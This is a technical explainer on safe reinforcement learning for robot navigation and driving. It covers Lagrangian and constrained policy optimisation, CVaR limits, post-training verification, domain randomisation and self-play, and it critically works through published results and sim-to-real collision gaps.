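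If the robot cannot randomise, there may be no fixed penalty for which the best solution to the constrained problem even ties for first. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives a one-variable example. The task is to minimise cos x, for an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin x at or below a limit between 0 and 1. The solution is the angle whose sine equals the limit. Replacing the limit with a penalty of fixed weight c means minimising cos x + c sin x, which always leads to one end of the range. If c is below 1, the result is 90 degrees, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, it is 0 degrees, which is more cautious than the limit requires. At c = 1 the two ends tie, and every angle between them, including the solution, is worse.

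A limit on the average chance of a collision allows a higher chance on some runs. When the robot takes the fast route, its chance of a collision is 10%, twice the limit, and its runs on the other route don't make the fast one safer for the people who use it. The limit also allows collisions to be concentrated in one place. If the robot trains equally often in 20 rooms, it can meet a 5% limit by never colliding in 19 of them and colliding every time in the twentieth. A designer who wants a collision rate of at most 5% in every room has to set a separate limit for each.

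### Lagrangian training

The usual way to solve a CMDP with a neural network is *Lagrangian training*. It repeats four steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes in the simulator with the current policy.
2. Average their total costs to estimate the policy's expected cost.
3. Adjust the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η × (estimated cost − d)), where η is a step size.

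Step 3 is ordinary training with a collision penalty of λ. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, a fixed penalty is the special case where η is zero, so λ never changes. When η is positive, the multiplier λ rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while the robot is below it, but never goes negative.

In the two-route example, let λ start at 0 and η be 60. The robot takes the fast route, its collision rate exceeds the limit by 0.05, and each update adds 3 to λ. After 13 updates λ is 39, and the fast route still scores slightly better. The next update raises λ to 42, and the robot switches to the slow route. Its collision rate is now 0.05 below the limit, so λ drops back to 39 and the robot returns to the fast route, alternating from then on. Averaged over these alternating updates, it earns 8 and collides in 5% of runs, the same as the best policy. But each policy uses only one route,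 so a designer who saves the latest policy when training stops gets either a 10% collision rate or a reward of 6.

The example assumes that the policy adapts fully to each new value of λ. Real training changes the policy gradually, which blurs the switch, but the difficulty is not limited to this example. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. They show that no fixed weighting of the three goals makes a robot learn this. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, the runs produced by updating the multipliers, taken together, meet the limits in the long term and earn close to the best possible reward. The proof does not cover any single policy from that sequence.

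The step size needs tuning too. Achiam and colleagues tried 0.001 and 0.01 in simulated robot tasks and kept the larger value because it worked better. If the step size is too small, the multiplier changes too late to enforce the limit, and if it is too large, the policy becomes overcautious. In one task, a four-legged robot roughly kept to its cost limit until it learned to run, at around update 350, and its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could increase. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept the cost within the limit in simpler tasks but could substantially reduce the reward.

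Still, a step size seems easier to choose than a penalty. In a classification task by Ramirez and colleagues, the Lagrangian method met its target with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, while none of the fixed penalties they tried met it. The method also found the right answer on their cosine example, provided they damped the multiplier's movements enough.

Rare collisions make the cost hard to estimate. Suppose the limit is 1%, each batch has 100 episodes, and the policy has a 1% chance of colliding in each episode. About 37% of batches will then contain no collision, and the multiplier will fall after each of them. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) describes a related bias in methods that reuse stored experience. In simulated navigation tasks, costs were rare, so the networks that predicted future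 cost underestimated it early in training, and the robots exceeded their limits. The paper calls this bias the main bottleneck for such tasks.

They also tested several methods in simulated traffic. Each collision counted as 10 points, and the limit was an expected 0.01 points per run. Ignoring discounting, that allows an average of one collision in 1,000 runs, or two in the 2,000 test runs of each scenario. A Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used learning algorithm, collided 194 times when overtaking, 33 times at an intersection and 55 times at a T-junction. Li and colleagues' proposed method collided 99, 12 and 21 times in the same scenarios.

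Li and colleagues trained each method only once. They deliberately set the limit close to zero so that the vehicles would exceed it throughout training and continue to be trained to reduce the cost. They attribute the poor overtaking results to the simulator, in which other vehicles change lanes instantly and without signalling. But the trained vehicles were tested in the same simulator, so the gap between the limit and the collision rate was not caused by a difference between training and test worlds.

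### Constrained policy optimisation

During Lagrangian training, the policy often exceeds the limit. Achiam and colleagues introduced *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) to keep the policy close to the limit after every update.

To do this, CPO has to predict the cost of a new policy before running it. It uses the *cost advantage* of an action, which is how much more future cost the action leads to than the current policy's average in the same state. The predicted cost of the new policy is the current policy's cost plus 1/(1 − γ) times the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in the states that the current policy visits.

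The prediction gets worse as the new policy moves away from those states. CPO therefore limits the average *KL divergence* between the two policies' action distributions, a measure of how much they differ, to at most a small number δ. Among the policies within this limit whose predicted cost is at most d, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If the current policy is so far over the cost limit that no such policy exists, CPO takes a step that only reduces the cost. CPO also uses a multiplier, but it recalculates the multiplier from scratch at each update, so it doesn't need the step size η.

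Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's true expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. An update can exceed the limit by at most the second term.

With the experiments' settings of γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 5,629ε. In one task the limit was 10, and the bound guarantees that an update exceeds it by at most 1 only if ε is below 0.00018. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 200, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.034. Reducing δ by a factor of 100 shrinks the second term only by a factor of 10.

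Achiam and colleagues present CPO as a practical approximation, because an update that strictly guaranteed the limit would take very small steps. Tangri and Calliess extend the bound to another kind of limit and note that the bound goes to infinity as the discount factor approaches 1. The bound also leaves out the error from estimating costs with a finite number of runs.

CPO did much better in the experiments than the bound suggests. The tasks simulated a moving point, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. CPO kept the cost close to the limit for most of training, while the Lagrangian method often went over or stayed too far under. Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties on the four-legged robot. With a penalty of 1, it ran up very large costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn reward. To add a margin of safety, they raised the cost in most tasks by the predicted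 chance of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. Both the bound and these results concern the expected cost in the simulator where the policy trains.

### An early comparison in map-free navigation

As far as Pfeiffer, Shukla and colleagues (2018) knew, *Reinforced Imitation* was the first work to use constrained training for navigation without a map. Their robot, a wheeled TurtleBot2, received laser distance readings and the direction and distance to its target. The policy first imitated routes from a conventional planner, then improved through reinforcement learning in simulated mazes.

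Each step in a crash had a cost of 1. A crash lasted about four steps, so a limit of 0.4 allowed roughly one crash in ten episodes. Pfeiffer and colleagues chose this limit after trying values from 0 to 0.6 in a simple environment, rather than deriving it from a safety requirement.

Pfeiffer and colleagues compared CPO with fixed collision penalties of 0.1 and 1.0. The smaller penalty led to about as many successful runs as CPO but far more crashes. The larger one reduced crashes to about CPO's level, but fewer runs succeeded. In 200 simulated runs on two unfamiliar maps, both penalty versions succeeded less often than the CPO version with the same imitation training. The best policy with their own network design used CPO and had imitated 1,000 routes from a more complex map. It reached its target in 79% of runs, and a simpler network with the same training did better.

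Early in training, the policies that started with imitation crashed far more than the constraint allowed, so CPO mainly reduced crashes, and the robots partly forgot how to reach the target before relearning it. A policy that started without imitation and was rewarded only for reaching the target mostly learned to avoid collisions and rarely got there. This resembles the way robots stay still when the collision penalty is large.

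On the real robot, in an unfamiliar environment, the policy with the 79% success rate completed five runs without a crash. Another CPO policy, which had imitated only ten routes, averaged 0.8 crashes per run, and one trained without imitation averaged 0.6. The real tests did not include the fixed-penalty policies, so the evidence that the constraint beat the penalties comes only from simulation. That comparison also covered just two penalty values, and one in between might have matched CPO.

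### Limiting the worst runs

A policy with a low average cost can still have a few very bad runs. Suppose one policy has a cost of 1 in each of 100 runs, while another has a cost of 0 in 95 runs and 20 in the other five. Both average 1. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen fraction of the runs with the highest costs. For the worst 10%, it is 1 for the first policy and 10 for the second, so only the first meets a CVaR limit of 2.

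The usual formula for the CVaR of a total cost C, with a worst fraction of 1 − α, is the minimum over u of

u + E[max(0, C − u)] / (1 − α).

The minimum occurs when u is the *value at risk*, the cost that only the worst fraction of runs exceeds. An algorithm can therefore estimate the CVaR by tracking this threshold and averaging the excess above it.

A CVaR limit adds nothing to a limit on collision probability if the cost is 1 for a run with a collision and 0 for a run without. If the collision probability p is below 10%, the worst 10% of runs include all the collisions, and their average cost is 10p. A CVaR limit of 0.5 is then the same as a 5% limit on the collision probability. CVaR helps only when the cost can take a range of values, as with impact speed or the time spent too close to an obstacle.

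The estimate also depends on few runs, since the worst 2% of a batch of 100 is two runs. Tangri and Calliess prove that the relative variance of CVaR estimates grows in inverse proportion to the fraction of runs used. Their method, Canary, limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a set amount. It applies Cantelli's inequality to the mean and variance of the cost alone to get an upper bound on that probability. The method is cautious because the bound has to hold for every distribution with that mean and variance.

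They tested it in a simulated navigation task that allowed at most 2% of runs to have a total cost above 100. Over the second half of training, an unconstrained policy exceeded 100 in 51.2% of runs. CPO, applied directly to the probability, did so in 6.0%, a CVaR version of CPO in 1.5%, and Canary in 1.1%. The last two each met the limit in 87% of 30 training runs. The average reward fell from 69.0 without a constraint to 12.1 with CPO, 6.4 with the CVaR version and 4.0 with Canary.

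### VIA in simulation

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a CVaR limit to a wheeled robot with a method called VIA. The simulated TurtleBot3 uses 20 lidar distances to cross a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight cylindrical obstacles, four of them placed at random. Each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle has a cost of 1. If the robot comes within 0.4 metres, the run counts as a collision and ends.

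VIA limits the average cost over the worst 10% of runs (the CVaR) to 10. After each batch, it adjusts its estimate of the value at risk, u, and raises the multiplier if u plus the average cost of all runs is above 10. This sum can be far below the CVaR. For example, if 95 of 100 runs cost 0 and five cost 40, the CVaR is 20, twice the limit, but u is close to 0 and the average cost is 2, so the multiplier would fall. He et al. use the average because their learned estimate of the worst costs relies on stored data from older policies, which makes it less reliable for updating the multiplier, though they do use it to update the policy.

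They compared VIA with six other methods, all rebuilt on TD3, a basic algorithm with no constraint of its own. TD7 is a later version of TD3. They trained each method five times and tested it on ten fixed pairs of start and goal positions.

| Method | What it limits | Success | Collisions | Average cost | "Safety rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 76.7% | 15.0% | not given | 98.4% |
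| TD7 | Nothing | 78.0% | 12.0% | not given | 95.1% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Average cost | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| RCPO | Average cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

SAC-Lagrangian, which limits the average cost, collided more than twice as often as TD3, which has no cost limit. He and colleagues attribute this to limiting only the average, which leaves rare, severe outcomes uncontrolled. But RCPO also limits the average, and it collided in only 4% of runs, less often than two of the three CVaR methods did. How a method estimates cost and updates its policy seems to matter at least as much as the type of limit.

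The definition of the cost may explain part of it. The cost counts steps near an obstacle, and a collision ends the run, which stops the count. If a robot spent two steps in the danger zone and then crashed in every run, its average cost and CVaR would both be 2, well within VIA's limit of 10, so only the reward would discourage it from crashing.

Testing VIA with different worst fractions gives better evidence for limiting the worst runs, because only the fraction changes. VIA collided in 12% of runs when it averaged over the worst 90%, which is close to an ordinary average. It collided in 10% when it averaged over the worst half, and in 1.7% when it averaged over the worst tenth. VIA's lead over RCPO is less certain, because their collision rates differ by 2.3 percentage points and each has a standard deviation of 4.9.

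### What VIA verifies

The last column of the table comes from a check He and colleagues ran after training. They took the states the robot passed through in the test runs and asked what the policy might have done if its readings had been slightly wrong.

For each state, the tool POLAR calculates the range of commands that the network could output if every input were off by up to 0.01. POLAR carries a polynomial and an error interval through the network layer by layer, so the range is guaranteed to contain every possible output. He et al. then take the lowest, middle and highest values of the forward speed and the turning speed, and simulate each of the nine combinations for one control step with a simple model of the robot's motion. If the robot stays more than 0.4 metres from every obstacle in all nine cases, the state counts as safe. The "safety rate" is the share of states that count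 as safe.

The guarantee covers only the network's range of outputs. He and colleagues state that the collision check tests samples and does not prove that the moving robot is safe. The check predicts only one step ahead, and its motion model can be wrong in the same ways as a simulator. An input error of 0.01 also cannot represent a tabletop that the lidar misses completely.

He and colleagues use the safety rate to argue that average cost can be misleading. RCPO had the lowest average cost, 1.17 against 1.52 for VIA, but VIA had a higher safety rate and fewer collisions. The safety rate can also be misleading. In the same table, TD3 had the second-highest safety rate, one percentage point above RCPO, even though TD3 collided in 15% of runs and RCPO in 4%.

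This can happen because the rate counts states, and most states in a run are far from a collision. Even in the runs where VIA collided, 94.4% of the states passed. A run of 100 steps that becomes unsafe only in the last five contributes 95 safe states and one collision.

### VIA on a real robot

He and colleagues then ran the trained policy 500 times on a Clearpath Jackal, in a laboratory laid out like the simulated arena.

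| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collisions | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| "Safety rate", all states | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| "Safety rate", successful runs | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| "Safety rate", runs with a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

The collision rate rose almost fivefold, to about 40 collisions in 500 runs, while the overall safety rate barely changed. He and colleagues take the steady safety rate as a sign that the policy keeps its verified margins under real conditions. It may instead mean that the safety rate is a poor measure of collisions. If all runs had the same length, 90 successful runs with a safety rate of 99.9% and eight collision runs with a rate of 91.0% would average 99.2%, the reported figure. The safety rate can therefore stay near 99% while one run in 12 ends in a collision.

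The range of possible commands was also nearly the same in both settings, at 0.019 and 0.020 metres per second for forward speed, so the network responded to small input errors on the real robot much as it had in simulation. He and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to sensor noise and delays in carrying out commands, but the check leaves out these delays. They give no real-world success or collision rates for the other methods, so the trials do not show whether a CVaR limit transfers better than a limit on the average or no limit.

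### A limit met only in the simulator

The multiplier update uses the cost from simulated episodes. Once that cost falls to the limit, the multiplier stops rising, regardless of how often the real robot would collide.

Suppose that the fast route has a 10% chance of a collision in reality but only 6% in simulation. After training, the robot can take the fast route five times out of six and still meet its 5% limit in simulation, but its real collision rate is 8.3%. If the simulated chance is 4%, the robot can take the fast route every time and still meet the limit in simulation. The multiplier stays at zero, the robot always takes the fast route, and it collides in 10% of real runs. In general, if collisions are k times rarer in simulation than in reality, a policy that uses its whole allowance in simulation will collide at k times the limit in reality.

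In this respect an oversized penalty can be safer than a limit. Suppose the fast route's collision risk is 5% in the simulator but 10% in reality. A robot trained with a 5% limit always takes the fast route, so it collides in 10% of real runs. A robot trained with a penalty of 100 values the fast route at 10 − 5 = 5, so it takes the slow route and never collides. The penalty still discourages collisions when the risk is below 5%, whereas constrained training gives up any safety margin below the limit if doing so earns more reward.

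If the only hazard is one the simulator lacks, such as the loose cable, λ falls to zero and training is the same as it would be without a constraint.

Tightening the limit in the simulator may not be enough to guarantee that the robot meets the intended limit in the real world. Suppose the discount factor is 0.995, as in CPO, each step costs at most 1, and the simulator's next-state probabilities are off by at most 0.001. By Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma, the real expected cost can exceed the simulated one by up to 33. A policy that meets a limit of 10 in the simulator could therefore have a real cost of 43, and even a simulated limit of zero would not guarantee a real cost of 10 or less. Some methods instead apply the limit to the worst of several possible environments. Constrained policies can also become unsafe when they receive unfamiliar observations, as Jeddi, Dehghani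 and Shafieezadeh (2021) point out in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, which is a further problem for a robot that sees only part of its surroundings.

Another response is to keep updating the multiplier after deployment. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose this for a different reason, to get around the lack of a single optimal policy. They train a policy that takes the multiplier as an input, start the multiplier at zero, and adjust it based on what the robot experiences during deployment. Their proof assumes that the policy is optimal for each multiplier in the environment where it runs, which training in an inaccurate simulator does not ensure.

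To limit collisions, the method would also need real crashes to learn from. In the two-route example, with a step size of 60 and an update after every 100 runs, the robot would crash about 140 times before it first tried the slow route. A larger step size would reduce that number, but the multiplier could not rise until the robot had crashed.

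## Training across many simulators: domain randomisation

A collision penalty and a cost limit both depend on the collisions in a single simulator. Domain randomisation instead trains one policy across many randomly varied simulators. A policy that works in all of them is more likely to work in a real building, even if none of the simulators matches that building exactly.

### The procedure

Let ξ stand for the simulator's settings, such as floor friction and sensor delay, and let ν be the distribution that the designer chooses for them. Training repeats three steps:

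1. Draw settings ξ from ν for each of many simulated robots.
2. Run the current policy for an episode under each draw, usually without giving it ξ.
3. Update the policy to raise the reward averaged over all the episodes.

The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from ν,

where J(π, ξ) is the expected total reward of π under settings ξ. The reward can still include a collision penalty. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, also write down a version with a cost limit, which adds the requirement

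E[C(π, ξ)] ≤ d,

where C(π, ξ) is the expected total cost. Both averages are over the designer's distribution, which is only a guess about the real world.

Randomisation supplements careful modelling. According to Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, engineers usually build and calibrate the best simulator they can, then randomise around it.

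Navigation researchers randomise most of the sources of model error listed earlier. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) simulates city driving, drawing a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle and multiplying its steering and acceleration commands by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Vehicles range in size from a bicycle to a bus, traffic lights change at random times, and pedestrians cross in random places. *NavRL++*, the training system for drones and legged robots, randomises delays, sensor noise, missed detections, obstacle layouts and goals. A policy that works from camera images also needs random textures and lighting.

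### From textures to friction

Researchers first used the method for images. In *CAD2RL* (2016), Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine trained a drone's camera policy entirely on rendered scenes with heavily randomised appearance, then flew a real quadrotor with it. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. According to He and Xu's 2026 survey, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, the detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A year after Tobin's work, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues extended the idea to dynamics by randomising mass, friction, damping and delay. A real robot then used the resulting policy to push objects without further training.

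Also in 2018, Jie Tan and colleagues found that randomising the dynamics was not enough for a four-legged robot. They first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

### Choosing the ranges

Most designers set the ranges by hand. For *NavRL++*, Xu and colleagues measured the delays in their sensor software and set the other ranges from estimates and experience with real robots.

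Some methods set the ranges automatically. OpenAI's *automatic domain randomisation* (2019), used to train a robot hand that manipulated a real Rubik's Cube, starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the policy improves. This keeps training difficult but manageable. However, the policy's success in simulation determines how far the ranges grow, so the final ranges may not include the real robot's parameters.

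Other methods fit the distribution to real data. *SimOpt* adjusts it until simulated runs resemble real ones. *BayRn* tries policies on the real robot and searches for the distribution that leads to the highest real reward. Both run policies on the real robot before the distribution is settled, so a robot learning to avoid collisions might crash.

Language models can also propose randomisation ranges. In *DrEureka* (2024), rewards and ranges written by a language model matched those of human designers. He and Xu consider it an open question whether this extends to safety-critical choices, and describe choosing ranges in general as still largely empirical.

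### Which errors matter most in NavRL++

Xu and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator with accurate sensor data and no added delay. They then introduced one kind of error at a time and measured how much the success rate fell. The test areas were 40 metres square, with 300 to 400 fixed obstacles and 60 to 100 moving ones. A run succeeded if the robot completed its route within the time limit.

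Missed detections lowered the success rate more than any other single fault. Deleting 30% of the detected moving obstacles cut it by more than 5% at every obstacle density. Sensor noise, sensor delay, command delay and a mismatched speed controller each cut it by roughly 1% to 3%. All of them together cut it by more than 10%, and by more than 15% in the most crowded scenes. Together they also made the robot's commands about 2.5 times less steady.

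This ranking depends on the size of each error. A detector that missed 5% of obstacles might well matter less than a long delay. The ranking also depends on how the obstacles go missing. If each deletion is independent, an obstacle disappears from five successive readings only about 0.2% of the time, whereas a real pedestrian behind a pillar stays hidden until the pedestrian or the robot moves.

Xu's team then fine-tuned the policy with all of these errors switched on, using two kinds of neural network, one that uses only the current readings and one that uses two seconds of history. The table shows average success rates over 10,000 runs in each of six test environments, again with all the errors switched on. Control effort measures how much the velocity changes from step to step, so a lower value means smoother motion.

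| Network | Fine-tuned with errors | Success, fixed obstacles only | Success, with moving obstacles | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current readings | No | 99.3% | 86.4% | 0.093 |
| Current readings | Yes | 68.8% | 85.8% | 0.081 |
| Two-second history | No | 99.7% | 81.3% | 0.043 |
| Two-second history | Yes | 99.9% | 88.3% | 0.048 |

Randomised fine-tuning raised the success rate of the network with history by seven percentage points among moving obstacles, but this left it only about two points ahead of the simpler network without fine-tuning. Its main advantage over that network is smoothness, since it uses about half the control effort. A better training schedule raised success much more. The team's previous system, NavRL, succeeded in only 45% of runs among moving obstacles.

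Fine-tuning cut the simpler network's success rate from 99% to 69% with fixed obstacles only, but barely changed it when there were moving obstacles as well. Xu and colleagues say only that fine-tuning did not improve this network. The scenes with moving obstacles contain the same fixed ones, so collisions are unlikely to be more common when nothing moves. The robot may instead have hesitated until it ran out of time, but the success rates do not distinguish timeouts from collisions.

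These tests used the same errors as the fine-tuning, so they do not show what happens if the real errors are different. A second set of tests gives better evidence on this because it used Gazebo, a simulator with its own physics, sensor models and robot mass. The final policy succeeded in 94%, 85% and 81% of runs there at three densities of moving obstacles, compared with 68%, 65% and 50% for NavRL. But NavRL also lacked the new network and training schedule, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from randomisation.

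On a real drone and a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, the same policy avoided approaching pedestrians and completed inspection and mapping tasks. Xu's team used a safety filter in these tests and did not report success or collision rates. They note that the policy can hesitate in gaps with less than 10 to 20 centimetres of clearance on each side, and that collisions remain a concern among dense moving obstacles.

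### Randomising the other drivers

The moving obstacles in *NavRL++* change direction at random, but real traffic reacts to what is around it. *Self-play* produces reactive traffic by having every vehicle run the policy being trained. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) did this on a very large scale for city driving. *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on a later driving simulator, describes this method as a combination of self-play and domain randomisation.

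In the Gigaflow simulator, one neural network controls all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Each has its own size, handling and reward weights, which set its penalties for collisions, running red lights and drifting out of its lane. As a result, some drivers are cautious and a few drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the vehicle it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to act without information about the other drivers' intentions. Gigaflow also stretches, shears and flips its eight maps at random, and adds noise to the vehicles' states and motion.

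A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run costs under $8,000.

In the best-known result, the trained policy drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured this in Gigaflow itself, under easier conditions than in training. They reduced the noise in the vehicles' motion, let the policy act more often, and set every driver's weights to prioritise safety. For comparison, they note that Americans drive about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison favours the policy because all the other road users were cautious copies of it.

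They also tested the policy on benchmarks built from recordings of real traffic, although the driving was still simulated. On nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and they judged that none was the policy's fault. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. They attributed 55.6% of these to unavoidable behaviour by the benchmark's simulated drivers and 41.7% to scenarios that began with a collision already under way. That left five collisions that the policy caused and could have avoided.

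Each Waymax scenario covers less than 100 metres, so all of them together cover at most about 4,400 kilometres. Five avoidable collisions in that distance is at least one every 880 kilometres, more than 3,000 times the incident rate in Gigaflow. The difference suggests that the 3-million-kilometre figure depends heavily on well-behaved traffic. The Waymax rate is not a forecast for real roads either, since Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that faulty perception data and erratic simulated drivers contributed to the five collisions. They also note that all their work took place in simulation and does not yet support claims about the physical world.

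Sisask and colleagues followed a similar approach, aiming to drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia. Their better policy, whose network was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, collided in 2.20% of Waymax scenarios, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. They consider their collision rates too high for real roads, and their policy also relies on perfect detection of everything nearby.

Their work does provide good evidence for randomising the dynamics. When they moved their policies to CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, those trained without the 10% variation in steering and acceleration steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. Randomisation therefore helped even though its ranges did not include CARLA's vehicle dynamics, which are more complicated than any fixed steering factor can represent.

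It did less to prepare the policies for human drivers. In 63 test scenes, a vehicle on a side road met one on the main road. There were no collisions, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the give-way line from the policy changed the behaviour in only one scene. When one policy controls both vehicles, any convention works as long as both follow it, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. Varying the reward weights does not necessarily solve this, because all the drivers still learn in the same traffic.

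*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that drive from camera images. Its results also come from simulation.

### Braking on an unknown floor

Friction gives a simple example of how a randomised policy can still be unsafe. Suppose a robot rounds a corner and finds a box half a metre ahead. On a floor with friction coefficient μ, it needs

v² / (2 × 9.81 × μ)

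metres to stop from speed v. It therefore avoids the box only if its speed is at most √(9.81μ) metres per second.

The designer draws the friction coefficient μ uniformly from 0.3 to 0.8 and allows an average collision risk of 5%. If the robot cannot tell how slippery the floor is before it brakes, the fastest it can drive within that limit is 1.79 metres per second. At that speed, it hits the box whenever μ is below 0.325, which is the lowest 5% of the range.

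On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.31, this robot hits the box every time. Training draws a new floor for each episode, so the slippery floors add little to the average collision rate. A real warehouse has much the same floor every day, so a robot working on a slippery one gets no benefit from the better grip of other floors in the training range.

The real floor's friction may also be outside the range used in training. If a leak reduces the friction coefficient to 0.25, the robot needs 65 centimetres to stop and again hits the box every time. The average collision risk in training does not reveal this, and widening the range of another property, such as the robot's mass, would not reveal it either.

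The designer could widen the friction range to 0.1 to 0.8. The robot would then stop safely on the wet floor, but to stay within the 5% limit it would have to slow to 1.15 metres per second everywhere, including on dry floors where it could stop from 2.80 metres per second. A policy with memory could do better by treating friction as a hidden part of the state and estimating it from how the robot responds as it drives.

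Slowing a robot down does not always make it safer. When Xu and colleagues lowered the speed limit in *NavRL++* from 2 to 1.5 metres per second, the success rate among moving obstacles fell from 88% to 81%.

Some methods give more weight to the simulators in which the policy performs worst. *EPOpt* (2017), for example, trains only on the worst-performing fraction. He and Xu conclude that the extra caution helps when the real environment is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise lowers performance needlessly.

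This failure has occurred on real robots. For a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, As and colleagues trained policies with a cost limit and ordinary domain randomisation. Both policies met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it in the real world. The real-world tests used five runs per policy for the car and ten for the Go1. The car policy also often overshot its target, so it earned less reward than a more cautious policy trained with SPiDR, the remedy they propose. SPiDR raises the cost wherever the randomised simulators disagree.

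### A cost limit that every simulator meets

As and colleagues also construct an example in which every simulator is nearly right and the policy meets its limit in all of them, but breaks it in reality. The navigation version below uses an error of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

A robot chooses between two doors, A and B. Either door can lead to a busy hall or a quiet one, and the robot then stays in that hall permanently. In the busy hall, it earns 1 point per step for useful work, but each step also has a cost of 1 because the robot gets too close to people. In the quiet hall, both the reward and the cost are zero.

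The costs start one step after the choice, so the total discounted cost of ending up in the busy hall is

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

The expected cost of a door is therefore 9 times the probability that it leads to the busy hall. All the simulators give the same probabilities, but the real probabilities are 0.1 higher.

| | Chance of the busy hall | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
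| Door A, every simulator | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Door B, every simulator | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Door A, real building | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| Door B, real building | 0.6 | 5.4 |

In simulation, door A's expected cost is exactly the limit of 5.4. Because the reward equals the cost, door A also has a higher reward than door B, so the best policy always takes door A. In the real building, that policy has an expected cost of 6.3. Only a policy that always takes door B would be safe there, and no choice of ν would produce that policy, because all the simulators are wrong in the same direction.

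Adding an accurate simulator does not fully solve the problem. Suppose half of the simulators have the original probabilities and half have the real ones. Door A now has an average cost of 5.85 and door B 4.95, so the best policy within the limit takes each door half the time. Its average cost across the simulators is exactly 5.4, but in the real building it is

0.5 × 6.3 + 0.5 × 5.4 = 5.85.

The policy still breaks the limit, because the simulators with too low a cost offset the accurate ones.

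As and colleagues prove that such an example exists for any error above zero and up to 0.25. The violation shrinks with the error. The real cost exceeds the limit by about 17% when the error is 0.1 and by 2% when it is 0.01. In this example the error matters only once, at the doors, whereas a robot on a long route can run into errors at every step.

### What theory guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove that domain randomisation can work without any real-world training data. Their result concerns the policy's *shortfall*, which is how much less reward it earns in an environment than the best policy for that environment would.

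One step of the proof shows how far the shortfall in one simulator can exceed the average. Suppose there are M equally likely simulators, and some policy has a shortfall of at most K in each. The policy trained with randomisation has the highest average reward, so its average shortfall is also at most K. Shortfalls are never negative, so its shortfall in any single simulator is at most M × K. With 100 simulators, if the policy falls short only in the one that matches reality, its shortfall there is 100 times the average.

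The rest of the proof constructs a policy with a small K. When the simulators are clearly different, this policy tries out informative actions, works out which simulator it is in, and then acts optimally for that one. When some are too similar to tell apart, it uses a more general exploration method. For runs of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 per step, the resulting bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to

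D × √(M³ × H × log(MH)),

where D is a limit on the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. This grows more slowly than H, so over a long enough run the average loss per step approaches zero. Chen's team also prove that no policy can avoid a shortfall that grows with √H in the worst case.

"Long enough" can be very long. If the constant factor that the result leaves out is 1, then with ten simulators and D = 100, the bound is lower than the largest possible reward only for runs of more than about 215 million steps, or about eight months of continuous driving at ten commands a second.

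The guarantee also assumes that the real environment is one of the simulators, that the policy has a memory, and that training finds the best possible policy. If the settings vary continuously, the distribution must give enough probability to simulators close to the real environment, and the policy must earn similar rewards in all of those simulators. The bound then involves dividing by that probability. Widening the ranges of the settings can bring the real environment inside them, but it also makes each sampled simulator less likely to resemble that environment.

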